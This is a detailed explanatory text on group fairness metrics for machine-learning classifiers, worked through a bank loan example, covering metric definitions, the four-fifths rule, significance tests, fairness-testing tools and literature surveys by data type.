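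The severity of the conflict depends largely on the gap between the base rates. With the bank's base rates of 0.60 and 0.40, equalized odds leaves an SPD of −0.10. If the rates were 0.60 and 0.55, the SPD would be −0.025, which would satisfy many requirements. It therefore makes sense to compare the base rates before deciding that a set of requirements is impossible or that the theorems can be ignored.

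### The two versions of average odds difference

AOD averages two gaps, and the formula given earlier keeps their signs. An absolute version removes the signs before averaging:

signed AOD = ½ [(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (TPR₀ − TPR₁)]

absolute AOD = ½ [|FPR₀ − FPR₁| + |TPR₀ − TPR₁|]

For the bank's original classifier, signed and absolute average odds difference (AOD) differ only in sign, −0.10 and 0.10, because both gaps are negative. Suppose instead that the women's true-positive rate is still 0.7 but their false-positive rate is 0.4. The true-positive gap is then −0.1 and the false-positive gap is +0.1. These cancel in signed AOD, which is 0, but absolute AOD is still 0.1.

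The second classifier is worse at judging women than men. It refuses more of the good borrowers among women and approves more of the bad ones, making 36 mistakes on 100 women against 24 on 100 men. A system that learned from too few women could easily behave like this, and signed AOD is poor at detecting it because the two gaps have opposite signs and offset each other in the average.

By the approval-rate formula, a group in which exactly half the people are creditworthy has an approval rate of ½ (TPR + FPR). Signed AOD is therefore the SPD the classifier would have if both groups had a base rate of one half, which is why the balanced test set described earlier gave −0.10. Testers can use it to check whether the classifier favours one group after allowing for base rates. An AOD of zero establishes equalized odds only if it is the absolute AOD.

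The literature uses one name for both the signed and absolute versions. Bellamy and colleagues define the signed version, and its formula appears in software-engineering papers such as *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?* (2020), *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021) and *FITNESS* (2023). The absolute version appears in Chen et al. (2022), *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, and the 2026 paper by Li and colleagues. *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (2022) reports the two as separate measures.

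Some papers, such as *Towards Fair Machine Learning Software* (2023), report every measure as an absolute value. For AOD, gaps of −0.1 and +0.1 give 0 if the absolute value is taken after averaging, but 0.1 if it is taken before.

The toolkits differ as well. In AIF360, the function `average_odds_difference` returns the signed version, and its documentation wrongly states that 0 "indicates equality of odds". A user reported this to AIF360's developers in April 2024. AIF360 also has the absolute version, called `average_odds_error` in its newer interface and `average_abs_odds_difference` in the older one.

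Developers of Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness toolkit, noticed the cancellation when someone proposed adding AOD. In the discussion *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, one reviewer asked whether the point of considering the two rates separately was to avoid it. Fairlearn reports the larger of the two gaps by default and offers their mean as an option, ignoring signs in both cases. Its function, `equalized_odds_difference`, unfortunately has the same initials as equal opportunity difference.

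The sign of SPD and the formula for EOD also vary between papers. *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness* (2023) calculates SPD by subtracting the unprivileged group's rate from the privileged group's, which would give the bank +0.20. *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* describes EOD as the gap in true-positive rates but prints a formula that adds the false-positive gap, which would double the bank's figure. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking the formulas, not just the abbreviations.

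### What each measure rewards and misses

The next table compares the bank's classifier with four alternatives. "Perfect" approves exactly the creditworthy applicants. "Random for women" approves 50 of the 60 creditworthy men and 50 women chosen at random, of whom on average 20 are creditworthy and 30 are not.

| Classifier | Men approved | Women approved | SPD | DI | EOD | Signed AOD | Absolute AOD |
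|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | −0.20 | 0.67 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Men's error rates for women | 60 | 50 | −0.10 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less accurate for women | 60 | 52 | −0.08 | 0.87 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Perfect | 60 | 40 | −0.20 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random for women | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 | −0.33 | +0.08 | 0.42 |

The last two rows illustrate Hardt and colleagues' objections to statistical parity. A bank can satisfy parity while choosing carefully in only one group, as with the green and purple applicants. A perfect classifier also violates parity whenever the groups' base rates differ. SPD and DI have the same values for the perfect classifier as for the original one, which refuses 12 creditworthy women. Signed AOD is little help with the lottery, because its value of +0.08 suggests a slight preference for women even though half of the creditworthy women are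 refused.

Statistical parity still has advantages. It is easy to calculate and explain, and it needs no true labels, which a bank may lack for new applicants and can never observe for people it refuses. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Chen et al. give a narrower reason for using SPD in research. Studies that compare methods for reducing bias measure how far each one shrinks a gap, and for that purpose it does not matter whether the original gap was justified.

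Equal opportunity and equalized odds take qualification into account, and a perfect classifier always satisfies both. Hardt and colleagues also argue that these measures give a lender an incentive to collect better data, because the lender bears the cost of predicting poorly for one group.

Equal opportunity does not measure what happens to people who are not creditworthy. A bank that approves 80% of creditworthy applicants of each sex has an EOD of zero even if it also lends to 90% of the women who cannot repay and a smaller share of the men who cannot. A woman who defaults can end up worse off than if the bank had refused her. Equalized odds would detect this difference between the sexes, but it is harder to satisfy, as Chen and colleagues note in their survey of fairness testing.

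*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds that equal false-positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure, partly because calibrated predictions almost always produce unequal rates when base rates differ. A bank could judge everyone by the same accurate standard and still wrongly approve more men, if more of the uncreditworthy men were borderline cases. This persuades me that a gap isn't always proof of discrimination, but I find it less convincing as a reason not to measure gaps, since they also reveal classifiers that work worse for one group.

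The more serious practical weakness of EOD and AOD is that they rely on the labels. Suppose ten of the women listed as bad risks in the bank's records would in fact repay. The improved classifier has equal error rates according to the records. If it approves these ten at the same 30% rate as the others listed as bad risks, it approves 35 of the 50 creditworthy women. Their real true-positive rate is then 0.70, so the real gap is −0.10 even though the measured EOD is zero. The mistake in the labels does not affect SPD.

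The COMPAS labels have this problem because they miss offenders whom the police never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, and warns that fairness results may mislead if offenders in one group are more likely to be caught. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports an experiment on hiring by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled the data to equalize base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study, a separate check for discrimination by employers, still revealed a disparity of about 10%.

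The error rate difference, a fifth measure that Chen et al. use, compares the groups' overall error rates. It has all of these problems, and it can also hide a difference in the risk of wrongful refusal. The bank's original classifier makes 24 mistakes on the men and 24 on the women, so the error rate difference is zero. Half of the mistakes in each group are refusals of creditworthy people, but fewer women than men are creditworthy, so a creditworthy woman has a 30% risk of refusal and a creditworthy man 20%.

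A bank that refuses everybody gets a perfect score on SPD, EOD and AOD, while DI becomes zero divided by zero, so researchers usually report accuracy alongside fairness. Chen et al. applied 17 bias-reduction methods in 938 combinations of method, task and model, and measures of predictive performance fell significantly in 53% of cases on average. A reader who saw only an improvement in SPD could not tell whether the method had treated women better or just made worse predictions for everyone.

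None of the measures shows why a gap between groups exists. They use only the prediction, the label and the protected attribute, and Hardt and colleagues proved that situations calling for different judgments about fairness can produce identical statistics. Bellamy and colleagues conclude that no single measure suits every context and that choosing one requires knowledge of the subject. For lending with reliable repayment records, I would start with the two error-rate gaps, reported separately, and add the statistical parity difference (SPD) with the base rates. Where the labels come from past human judgments, SPD deserves more weight.

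### How often researchers use each measure

Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, classified 95 papers from a search last updated in September 2025. Group fairness is the subject of 56 papers and individual fairness of 36, with some papers covering both. The counts for the four measures are:

| Measure | Papers out of 95 |
|---|---|
| AOD and related measures | 26 |
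| SPD, demographic parity and related measures | 25 |
| EOD and related measures | 24 |
| DI | 13 |

Individual fairness has no comparable standard measure, according to Nepomuceno and Petrillo, because papers apply many different ones inconsistently.

The lists of papers behind these counts show that studies tend to use several of the measures together. Seventeen papers use AOD, SPD and EOD, and 12 of the 13 that use DI also use SPD. Toolkits such as AIF360 are probably part of the reason, since they calculate all four from the same predictions. Reporting several measures is good practice because they conflict, but reporting both SPD and DI adds little because they compare the same two rates. Half of the 56 papers on group fairness are listed under none of the four. The table's first row combines AOD with "related" measures, so we cannot tell how many of its 26 papers used a version in which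 opposite gaps cancel.

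## How a measured gap becomes a test result

The bank in the loan example approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so its SPD is −0.20 and its DI is 0.67. To turn these measurements into a pass or fail, a tester must decide how large a gap counts as a fairness bug. Testers set a fixed threshold, check whether the gap is statistically significant, or compare it with a baseline such as the training data. The same bank can pass one of these checks and fail another.

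### Fixed thresholds and the four-fifths rule

The limit of five percentage points in the credit-scoring example was a fixed threshold. Chen and colleagues report in their survey of fairness testing that engineers can set such a threshold from experience, but that finding an appropriate value for each measure remains difficult. They regard the choice of measure as a requirements problem, which a model's developers may have to settle with the people who will use its decisions.

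The usual threshold for DI is 0.8, which researchers borrowed from American employment law. In 1971, California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of 32 professionals who drew up the test, and the state published it the following year. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths rule, the agencies treat a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer that hires 50% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants has a ratio of 0.40, far below the 0.8 threshold.

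The agencies wrote the rule for employment decisions such as hiring and promotion, and they used it to find cases that deserved a closer look. A ratio below 0.8 did not prove illegal discrimination, because the employer could still show that the practice was related to the job and necessary to the business. Under the Guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 could still count against the employer if the difference was significant both statistically and practically. American courts have questioned the 0.8 threshold as arbitrary since the 1980s.

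Researchers probably adopted the number because DI is the same kind of ratio and 0.8 had official backing. But a DI below 0.8 is only a reason for further inquiry, and a tester who fails a program on that basis gives the bank no chance to justify the gap. Even the perfect classifier in the loan example would fail, with a DI of 0.67.

A fixed ratio also allows gaps of very different sizes. If a bank approves 90% of men, it can approve as few as 72% of women, a gap of 18 percentage points. If it approves 5% of men, the largest permitted gap is one point. The result can depend on which outcome the tester counts. Verma and Rubin's classifier passes on good scores, where the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.93, but fails on bad scores, where the ratio is 0.76.

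The rule's legal standing has weakened since President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. The order told federal agencies to stop disparate-impact enforcement and remove the theory from their regulations, but it did not change statutes or court precedents. In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a rule to eliminate disparate-impact liability. In June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, are unconstitutional. The EEOC's chair has since cited an Office of Legal Counsel opinion on the Uniform Guidelines, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

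The EEOC plans to withdraw its part of the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the final rule was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, though other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines. The EEOC had apparently not issued the rule by early December 2026, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the agency's published plans do not change existing law. Teams testing hiring software for American employers have good reason to follow these developments, but the 0.8 threshold was already just a convention for programs that decide on loans or bail.

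### Significance tests

A gap can be an accident of who happened to be in the test set. A significance test estimates how often a gap at least this large would arise by chance if the program really favoured neither group. For two approval rates, testers can use the two-proportion z-test:

*z* = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ √[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀)]

Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the approval rates for men and women, *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of men and women tested, and *r* is the approval rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. By convention, a gap is significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens in about 5% of tests when the true rates are equal.

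The bank approves 100 of its 200 applicants, so *r* is 0.5 and

*z* = 0.20 ÷ √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 0.20 ÷ 0.071 = 2.8

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 tests, so the bank fails. Now suppose the tester has only 20 men and 20 women, and the bank approves 12 of the men and 8 of the women. The approval rates are still 60% and 40%, but

*z* = 0.20 ÷ √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/20 + 1/20)] = 0.20 ÷ 0.158 = 1.3

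By this calculation, chance would produce such a gap about one time in five, so the bank passes. The table also includes a much larger test with a tiny gap.

| Men approved | Women approved | SPD | DI | *z* | Threshold of 0.8 for DI | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | −0.20 | 0.67 | 2.8 | Fail | Fail |
| 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | −0.20 | 0.67 | 1.3 | Fail | Pass |
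| 10,100 of 20,000 | 9,900 of 20,000 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 2.0 | Pass | Fail |

With approval rates of 60% and 40%, the gap becomes statistically significant at about 50 applicants of each sex. A company with this gap could therefore pass by testing fewer people, and one that tested 40,000 people could fail over a gap of only one percentage point.

The choice of measure also changes the sample size. Equal opportunity counts only creditworthy applicants, which leaves 60 men and 40 women of the 200 people in the bank's test. Their true-positive rates of 0.80 and 0.70 give a *z* of 1.1. The classifier therefore passes on equal opportunity, though it fails on approval rates, because the gap is smaller and the sample is half the size.

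A non-significant result is weak evidence that a program is fair. For the 20 men and 20 women, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, runs from 50 percentage points in the men's favour to 10 points in the women's. A stricter oracle would pass the program only if the whole interval lay within the permitted gap, which requires far more people. Even if the bank approved exactly half of each sex in the test, the tester would need about 770 men and 770 women to rule out a true gap of more than five points. German Credit has 1,000 applicants, and a common split leaves 300 for testing.

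The z-test relies on an approximation that is rough for small samples. Chen and colleagues describe an alternative, the permutation test by DiCiccio and colleagues. The tester keeps the program's outputs unchanged, shuffles the labels "man" and "woman" among the applicants, and recalculates the gap. After many shuffles, the tester counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. For the 12 men and 8 women above, this happens in about 34% of all possible shuffles, so the evidence of a bug is even weaker than the z-test suggests. The method also works for other measures, including ones with no convenient formula for chance variation.

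A significance test checks whether chance could plausibly explain a measured gap, and a threshold limits how large the gap may be. A sensible requirement would use both. The bank could state the largest gap it will accept and how sure it wants to be that the true gap is smaller. It would then know, before testing starts, how many applicants it needs to test.

### Comparison with a baseline

Some testers instead check whether the software made an existing gap worse. In an approach that Chen and colleagues attribute to Zhao and colleagues, the tester calculates a fairness measure on the training data, has the trained model label new cases, and calculates the same measure on those labels. If the gap is larger in the model's labels than in the training data, the model has amplified the bias in the data.

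If the training data have the same base rates as the bank's applicants, the baseline gap equals the gap in the classifier's approvals. The bank therefore passes this test, although it failed both the DI threshold and the significance test. A classifier that approved 65 men and 35 women would widen the gap to −0.30 and fail.

Wang and Russakovsky later showed that Zhao and colleagues' measure mixed up different kinds of amplification and did not account for the groups' different base rates. They proposed a measure that separates the directions of amplification.

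A baseline helps an engineer find out whether training introduced a problem, but it is a poor guide to whether women have fair access to loans. If earlier loan officers underrated women, the software can reproduce their decisions exactly and still pass.

### Where the test inputs come from

The size of the gap depends on which people are in the test, whichever rule the tester applies. The tester can use existing records or have a tool generate new ones, search for them or alter real ones.

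Galhotra and colleagues' tool Themis generates the applicants used to test a program. The tester lists the attributes an applicant can have and chooses the protected one. Themis fills in the other attributes at random, varies the protected attribute, and records the program's output. It repeats this many times and calculates two scores. The causal score is the share of applicants for whom changing the protected attribute changes the output, and the group score is the gap between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes.

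Suppose the tool generates 1,000 applicants and submits each applicant twice, once as a man and once as a woman. The program approves 350 of the men and 300 of the women, so the group score is five percentage points. It approves only the man in 70 pairs and only the woman in 20, so the decision differs in 90 pairs and the causal score is 9%.

The group score is hard to interpret because it describes a population that does not exist. Random generation gives men and women the same spread of incomes, jobs and savings, and it produces unusual people as readily as typical ones. A program might, for example, approve everyone above an income threshold that 60% of real men and 40% of real women exceed. The gap would be 20 points among real applicants but zero, apart from chance, among random ones, because the invented women earn as much as the invented men.

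Random testing can also overstate the gap. Another program approves everyone except women over 77. If the tool picks ages evenly between 18 and 97, a quarter of the invented women are over 77, and the gap is 25 points. If only 1% of the bank's female applicants are that old, the real gap is one point. The bug is serious either way, and random testing is a good way to find it, but the 25-point score doesn't measure how many of the bank's customers the bug affects. More realistic inputs would fix this, but choosing them requires data on real applicants, and a tester who has that data can run the group test on it directly.

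TestSGD, a 2023 tool for testing neural networks, starts from real records. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the tool works in three steps:

1. It generates rules that pick out common subgroups by combining protected attributes, such as "female and under 30". Each rule divides all possible inputs into those that satisfy it and those that do not.
2. It makes small random changes to the original training samples to obtain more samples. For a loan applicant, this might mean a slightly different income or loan amount.
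3. It runs the network on the samples and calculates the difference in favourable rates between people inside and outside the subgroup.

Because each new sample stays close to a real person's record, the samples largely preserve the differences in income or employment that random generation erases. A tester can also use them to check whether a subgroup's result depends on tiny details of the records. But suppose a tester made ten near-identical versions of each of the 20 men and 20 women above, and the program treated them all like the originals. It would approve 120 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, and *z* would rise from 1.3 to 4.0 even though the copies are not new people. Because the tool relies on common subgroups, it can also miss the smallest ones, such as the two Native American women in the COMPAS data.

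FairVis (2019) helps testers choose which subgroups to examine when there are too many to inspect one by one. Five attributes with four values each, for example, produce 1,024 complete combinations. FairVis groups similar records in the training data into clusters, then uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of values is, to identify the attributes that characterise each cluster. If nearly everyone in a cluster is a woman who rents her home, sex and housing have low entropy there and describe the cluster well. Finally, the tool calculates group fairness measures for the clusters and ranks them, so that the tester can examine the groups for which the model may work worst.

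The tester can use this list to decide where to look, but should not treat it as a test result. When a tool compares many groups, some will do badly by chance. If a program is fair to 20 groups and the tester checks each one at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 64%, assuming the checks are independent. The tester should recheck any suspicious group on records that the search did not use.

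Chen and colleagues list 18 papers on generating test inputs by search. All but two, TestSGD and FairVis, target individual fairness, usually by altering a protected column in a record. Across all 100 papers they had collected by spring 2023, however, 46% study group fairness, 46% individual fairness and 8% both.

They attribute the pattern to the different inputs that the two kinds of test need. A group test can use existing records, because any large dataset that records sex contains men and women whose outcomes a tester can compare. An individual test needs two people who differ only in the protected attribute, and such pairs are rare in real data, so researchers have to create them. This explains the pattern well, and it also means that most group tests cover only populations that already appear in records.

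### What a pass can hide

The bank could bring its SPD to zero by approving 60 men and 60 women, 50 of each, or 40 of each. All three options pass every test described above that uses approval rates, but women gain 20 loans in the first, women gain ten and men lose ten in the second, and men lose 20 in the third.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, studied which of these happens when engineers repair a biased classifier. They tested the three most widely adopted methods for reducing bias and five recent ones from software fairness research. They used five tabular datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and four types of model. This gave 32 tasks with one protected attribute and 12 with two. For each task, they trained and tested the models 20 times with and without each method, on different random splits of the data, and checked whether each group's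 rates had changed significantly.

Applying eight methods to the 32 tasks with one attribute gives 256 comparisons. The table shows how many had a significant change in each direction.

| Rate | Privileged group: fell | Privileged group: rose | Unprivileged group: rose | Unprivileged group: fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable outcomes | 133 | 19 | 164 | 8 |
| True positives | 130 | 19 | 142 | 11 |
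| False positives | 117 | 17 | 156 | 7 |

The methods usually narrowed the gap by both lowering the privileged group's favourable rate and raising the unprivileged group's. Reweighting, a typical example, gives some training records more influence than others. On average, it lowered the privileged group's rate from 0.489 to 0.446 and raised the unprivileged group's from 0.348 to 0.385. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model to make its predictions less dependent on the protected attribute, lowered the privileged group's rate from 0.489 to 0.462 but raised the unprivileged group's only from 0.348 to 0.354. About 80% of the narrowing under adversarial debiasing therefore came from giving fewer people in the privileged group the favourable outcome, which the SPD alone would not show.

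The pattern was similar with two protected attributes. The favourable rate fell significantly for the most privileged of the four subgroups in 41 of 84 comparisons, and rose for the least privileged in 57.

Chen, Li and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, which is a little too strong because the gains and losses do not cancel exactly. MirrorFair, the method they consider the best available, raised the overall share of favourable outcomes by 0.023 on average. The harm to the privileged group also depends on which members lose out. A bank that stops lending to men who would have defaulted may do them no harm, but the fall in true-positive rates means some creditworthy men lose loans as well.

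Earlier studies of image and text systems had found a worse result called levelling down, in which methods reduced the gap by lowering performance for every group, or for the best-served group without helping the worst-served. One proposed explanation is that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly under a fairness constraint and then do poorly on new data. The models for tabular data still made errors on 9% of their training cases on average, and their effects on each group were similar in training and testing. This fits the explanation, but the study did not run image or text models for comparison.

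In a further experiment, Chen, Li and colleagues applied MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, this raised the privileged group's favourable rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and left the unprivileged group's almost unchanged. Accuracy was about the same, but SPD was significantly worse in 16 tasks and better in only one. Ordinary MirrorFair would therefore often score better under an oracle based on SPD, even though it gives the privileged group fewer favourable outcomes and the unprivileged group almost no more.

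The one-sided version has a drawback that the study's measures do not capture. A bank that corrects its predictions only for women treats applicants differently because of their sex, which may fail the causal test and could be unlawful. The bank also needs money for the extra loans, although the overall favourable rate rose by only 0.01 more than with ordinary MirrorFair. Engineers should report each group's rates before and after any repair, alongside the gap.

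### How practitioners choose measures

The professionals whom de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed in June and July 2024 seldom work with such rules. They worked on four projects: a sign-language translator, predictive models for the energy industry, language models for education, and facial recognition. They said they measured bias mostly with accuracy, precision and recall, which are general measures of predictive performance. Some also ran A/B tests to see whether a model behaved differently for particular users.

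Several interviewees were unhappy with the measures they had. One said the team did not always have clear measures, which made bias hard to identify. Another recalled measures that had made the model seem to perform well when it did not, and a third warned that accuracy can be misleading when the data are unbalanced. Interviewees also mentioned pressure to deliver quickly and a lack of specialised tools. Data scientists and programmers did most of the checking, with little involvement from professional testers.

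The loan example supports the complaint about misleading measures. Over all 200 applicants, the bank's accuracy is 76%. Its precision, the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy, is also 76%, and so is its recall, the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan. None of these figures shows a difference between men and women. But recall is another name for the true-positive rate, and calculating it separately for each sex gives 80% for men and 70% for women. The difference is the EOD. Teams that already measure recall could therefore start testing for equal opportunity without a new tool, provided they know which group each person belongs to.

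## What surveys of the research found about data types

Of the four projects that de Souza Santos and colleagues studied, only the predictive models for the energy industry probably used tabular data. Software engineers who publish on fairness testing, however, have mostly tested programs that read tables. The evidence comes from surveys, in which researchers collect papers by stated rules and count how many tested each type of data.

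### The survey of 100 papers

Chen and colleagues searched DBLP, which covers more than 1,800 computer-science journals and 5,800 conferences and workshops. On 12 March 2023 they ran 48 searches, each pairing "fair", "bias" or "discrimination" with one of 16 other words, such as "software", "learning", "test" or "detect". The searches returned 7,674 hits, including duplicates. Two of the researchers checked the hits by hand and kept 67 papers. In April and May the team added 25 more by following the references in those papers and the later papers that cited them. They then asked the people who had written the collected papers to check the survey. Those people suggested 15 more papers, eight of which qualified.

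A paper qualified if it introduced an aspect of fairness testing for machine-learning software, or presented an approach, study, framework or tool for it. The rule is broad enough to include, for example, papers that check training data for bias and papers that test whether methods for reducing bias work.

None of the search words refers to a type of data, so the search had no explicit bias toward tabular data. It could still have missed work from other fields. For example, a study of "accuracy disparities" in face recognition might use none of the first three search words, and Chen and colleagues would then have found it only through another paper's references or an author's suggestion.

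Of the 100 papers, 55 tested software that uses tabular data, 24 text and 24 images. Speech accounted for about one paper, as did recommendation systems, which work from records such as film ratings. The total is 105 because five papers used more than one type of data, and Chen and colleagues counted them under each.

### Software engineering and other fields

About 49 of the 100 papers appeared in software-engineering journals and conferences, 42 in artificial-intelligence venues, and the rest in venues for fields such as computer security and human-computer interaction. Of the software-engineering papers, 79% used tabular data, 17% text and 8% images. Chen and colleagues give no separate percentages for the other venues, but subtraction gives a fair estimate.

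| Data type | All 100 papers | Software-engineering venues (48 or 49 papers) | Other venues (51 or 52 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 55 | 38 or 39 | 16 or 17 |
| Text | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Images | 24 | 4 | 20 |

The ranges allow for rounding. The three published percentages match 38, eight and four papers out of 48, but no whole number out of 49 rounds to 79%, so the percentages may leave out one paper.

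Outside software engineering, only about a third of the papers used tabular data, and nearly 40% used images, the most common type. The focus on tabular data is therefore found mainly in software engineering, and miscounting one or two papers would not change that conclusion.

The overall figure of 55% is less reliable because it averages two very different literatures. If Chen and colleagues had found twice as many papers from other fields, with the same mix of data, the tabular share would have been about 47%. The number of such papers a survey finds depends partly on vocabulary. A computer-vision researcher who compares error rates by skin tone may not call this "fairness testing", whereas a software engineer probably would. The 79% figure is less affected by this problem.

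### What the tested programs do

Chen and colleagues also counted the tasks on which researchers tried out their methods. The table shows ten of the 28 tasks they list.

| Task | Papers |
|---|---|
| Predicting income | 49 |
| Predicting credit risk | 33 |
| Predicting reoffending or crime | 26 |
| Predicting who will take out a bank deposit | 24 |
| Recognising or analysing faces | 16 |
| Holding conversations or generating text | 9 |
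| Judging the sentiment of a text | 8 |
| Tagging or classifying images | 7 |
| Recognising speech | 1 |
| Predicting where pedestrians will walk | 1 |

Of the 55 papers that use tabular data, 49 (89%) include the same task, income prediction.

The totals overlap because many papers test several tasks. When the 28 tasks are grouped by the type of data they normally use, there are about 166 uses of tabular tasks, 25 of text tasks and 24 of image tasks. A typical tabular paper covers about three tasks, and a typical image or text paper covers one. Tabular tasks account for roughly three-quarters of task uses, but only 55% of the papers used them, so anyone describing how far tabular data dominates needs to state whether they are counting papers or experiments.

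The research on images is also narrow. Two-thirds of the image-task uses concern faces. The one paper on pedestrians compared how well models predicted the paths of people from different demographic groups. Such models start with people's known positions. Pedestrian detection, the separate task of finding people in a picture, does not appear among the 28.

### Neural networks that read tables

Chen and colleagues found that most papers before 2019 tested machine learning in general, but that papers on deep learning then became more common. Deep learning uses neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple calculations and learn the settings of those calculations from data. In all, 50 papers dealt with deep learning, 41 with general machine learning and eight with both.

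Fairness research on deep learning can still use tabular data, even though deep learning is best known for its success with images, speech and text. A neural network accepts any list of numbers, and a row of the Adult dataset becomes such a list once someone replaces words such as "married" with numerical codes.

The survey's counts imply that at least eight of the 58 deep-learning papers used only tabular data. At most 50 of the 100 papers used any other type of data, so at least 50 used tables alone, and only 42 papers did not cover deep learning. The real number is probably much higher than eight, because several of the best-known tools for testing neural networks work on tables.

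One tool, the Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), calculates a neural network's gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. For a lending program, ADF would use the gradient to look for applicants close to the boundary between approval and refusal, where a change of sex or race is most likely to reverse the decision. EIDIG, a later tool, speeds up the search by calculating fewer gradients.

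In *Contexts Matter* (2024), Du and Chen reviewed 53 papers on fairness testing for deep learning. The tools these papers evaluated most often were ADF, EIDIG and Aequitas, the last of which searches for discriminatory inputs without looking inside the model. Du and Chen then ran all three on 12 datasets, including Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. They had decided in advance to use only tabular data, so their selection doesn't show how common tabular data is in the field. But they also required each dataset to have appeared in more than one peer-reviewed paper, so researchers already had plenty of shared tables for testing neural networks.

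### Comparison with other surveys

Three other surveys help to check the result. They are one by Soremekun and colleagues, one by Nepomuceno and Petrillo, and *Software Unfairness Detection in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2026), which maps research published from 2010 to 2025. The last column of the table contains both published percentages and limits calculated from the surveys' dataset counts.

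| Survey | Papers | Latest papers | What qualified | Share using tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soremekun and colleagues | 164 | Early 2022 | Research on fairness as a property of learning-based software | 78%, probably of 42 papers |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 | Spring 2023 | Fairness testing of machine-learning software | 55%; 79% in software-engineering venues |
| Nepomuceno and Petrillo | 95 | September 2025 | Peer-reviewed research on software fairness | At least 51% |
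| *Software Unfairness Detection in Machine Learning-based Systems* | 67 | 2025 | Research on detecting unfairness in machine learning | At least 30% |

Apart from Chen and colleagues, only Soremekun and colleagues give percentages by type of data. They gathered 420 papers from leading venues in several fields, fairness conferences and keyword searches, and kept 164. Of these, 64% used only structured data, which in practice means tables, 14% used both structured and unstructured data, and 21% used only unstructured data, such as text, images, speech and program code. Tables therefore appeared in 78% of the papers, almost the same share as Chen and colleagues found in software-engineering venues.

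The percentages probably describe only the 42 papers that Soremekun and colleagues list from venues in software engineering, programming languages and security, not all 164 papers. Counts of 27, six and nine out of 42 would round to 64%, 14% and 21%. They also describe the neglect of text, images and sound as a feature of the software-engineering community. If this reading is right, their survey supports the 79% figure but adds nothing about other fields. The support isn't independent, because the two surveys share many papers, such as those on Themis, ADF and EIDIG. The counts given here come from the 2022 version of their survey, and a journal version appeared in October 2025.

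The surveyed papers used 19 structured datasets about 80 times in total, and 23 unstructured datasets about two dozen times. Papers on tabular data reuse the same few datasets, while a paper on images or text is likely to use one that no other paper in the survey uses.

Lists of popular datasets are a poor guide to what the field studies. If twenty papers each used a different collection of photographs, none of those collections would appear on such a list. Nepomuceno and Petrillo list the nine datasets used most often in the 95 papers they reviewed. All nine are tables, from Adult, used in 48 papers, to Diabetes, used in five. Because Adult alone appears in just over half of the papers, most of them used tables, whatever data the others used. Neural networks appear in 31 of the 95 papers, which fits the evidence that researchers often test them on tables.

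The 2026 mapping study found Adult in 20 of its 67 papers, German Credit in 15 and COMPAS in 11. It states that together they make up almost two-thirds of dataset use, apparently by adding the three percentages, which would count a paper that used all three datasets three times. The figures show only that between 20 and 46 papers (30% to 69%) used at least one of them. The study therefore does not establish whether most of its papers used tabular data.

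### How the search affects the count

Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer-science papers with both "software" and "fairness" in the title, abstract or keywords. They ran the search in August 2024, updated it in September 2025, and found 1,722 records in total. They screened these down to 87 papers, then followed citations to add eight more that also met the requirement to contain both words.

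Researchers who write about face recognition for a computer-vision audience have little reason to use the word "software", so the search favours the community in which tabular data is most common. Nepomuceno and Petrillo also excluded papers shorter than eight pages and work that had not been peer reviewed, so short workshop papers and recent preprints are missing. Their collection is good evidence about research described as software fairness, but not about all research on unfair programs.

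The 2026 mapping study started its search with "fairness" and "machine learning" and added related terms. This is a better way to reach other fields, but it produced 1,805 records that needed careful screening, which sometimes failed. One of the 67 papers it kept, *Trained biased number representation for ReRAM-based neural network accelerators*, is about how computer chips represent numbers and has nothing to do with discrimination. In a collection this small, a few such mistakes can noticeably shift a percentage.

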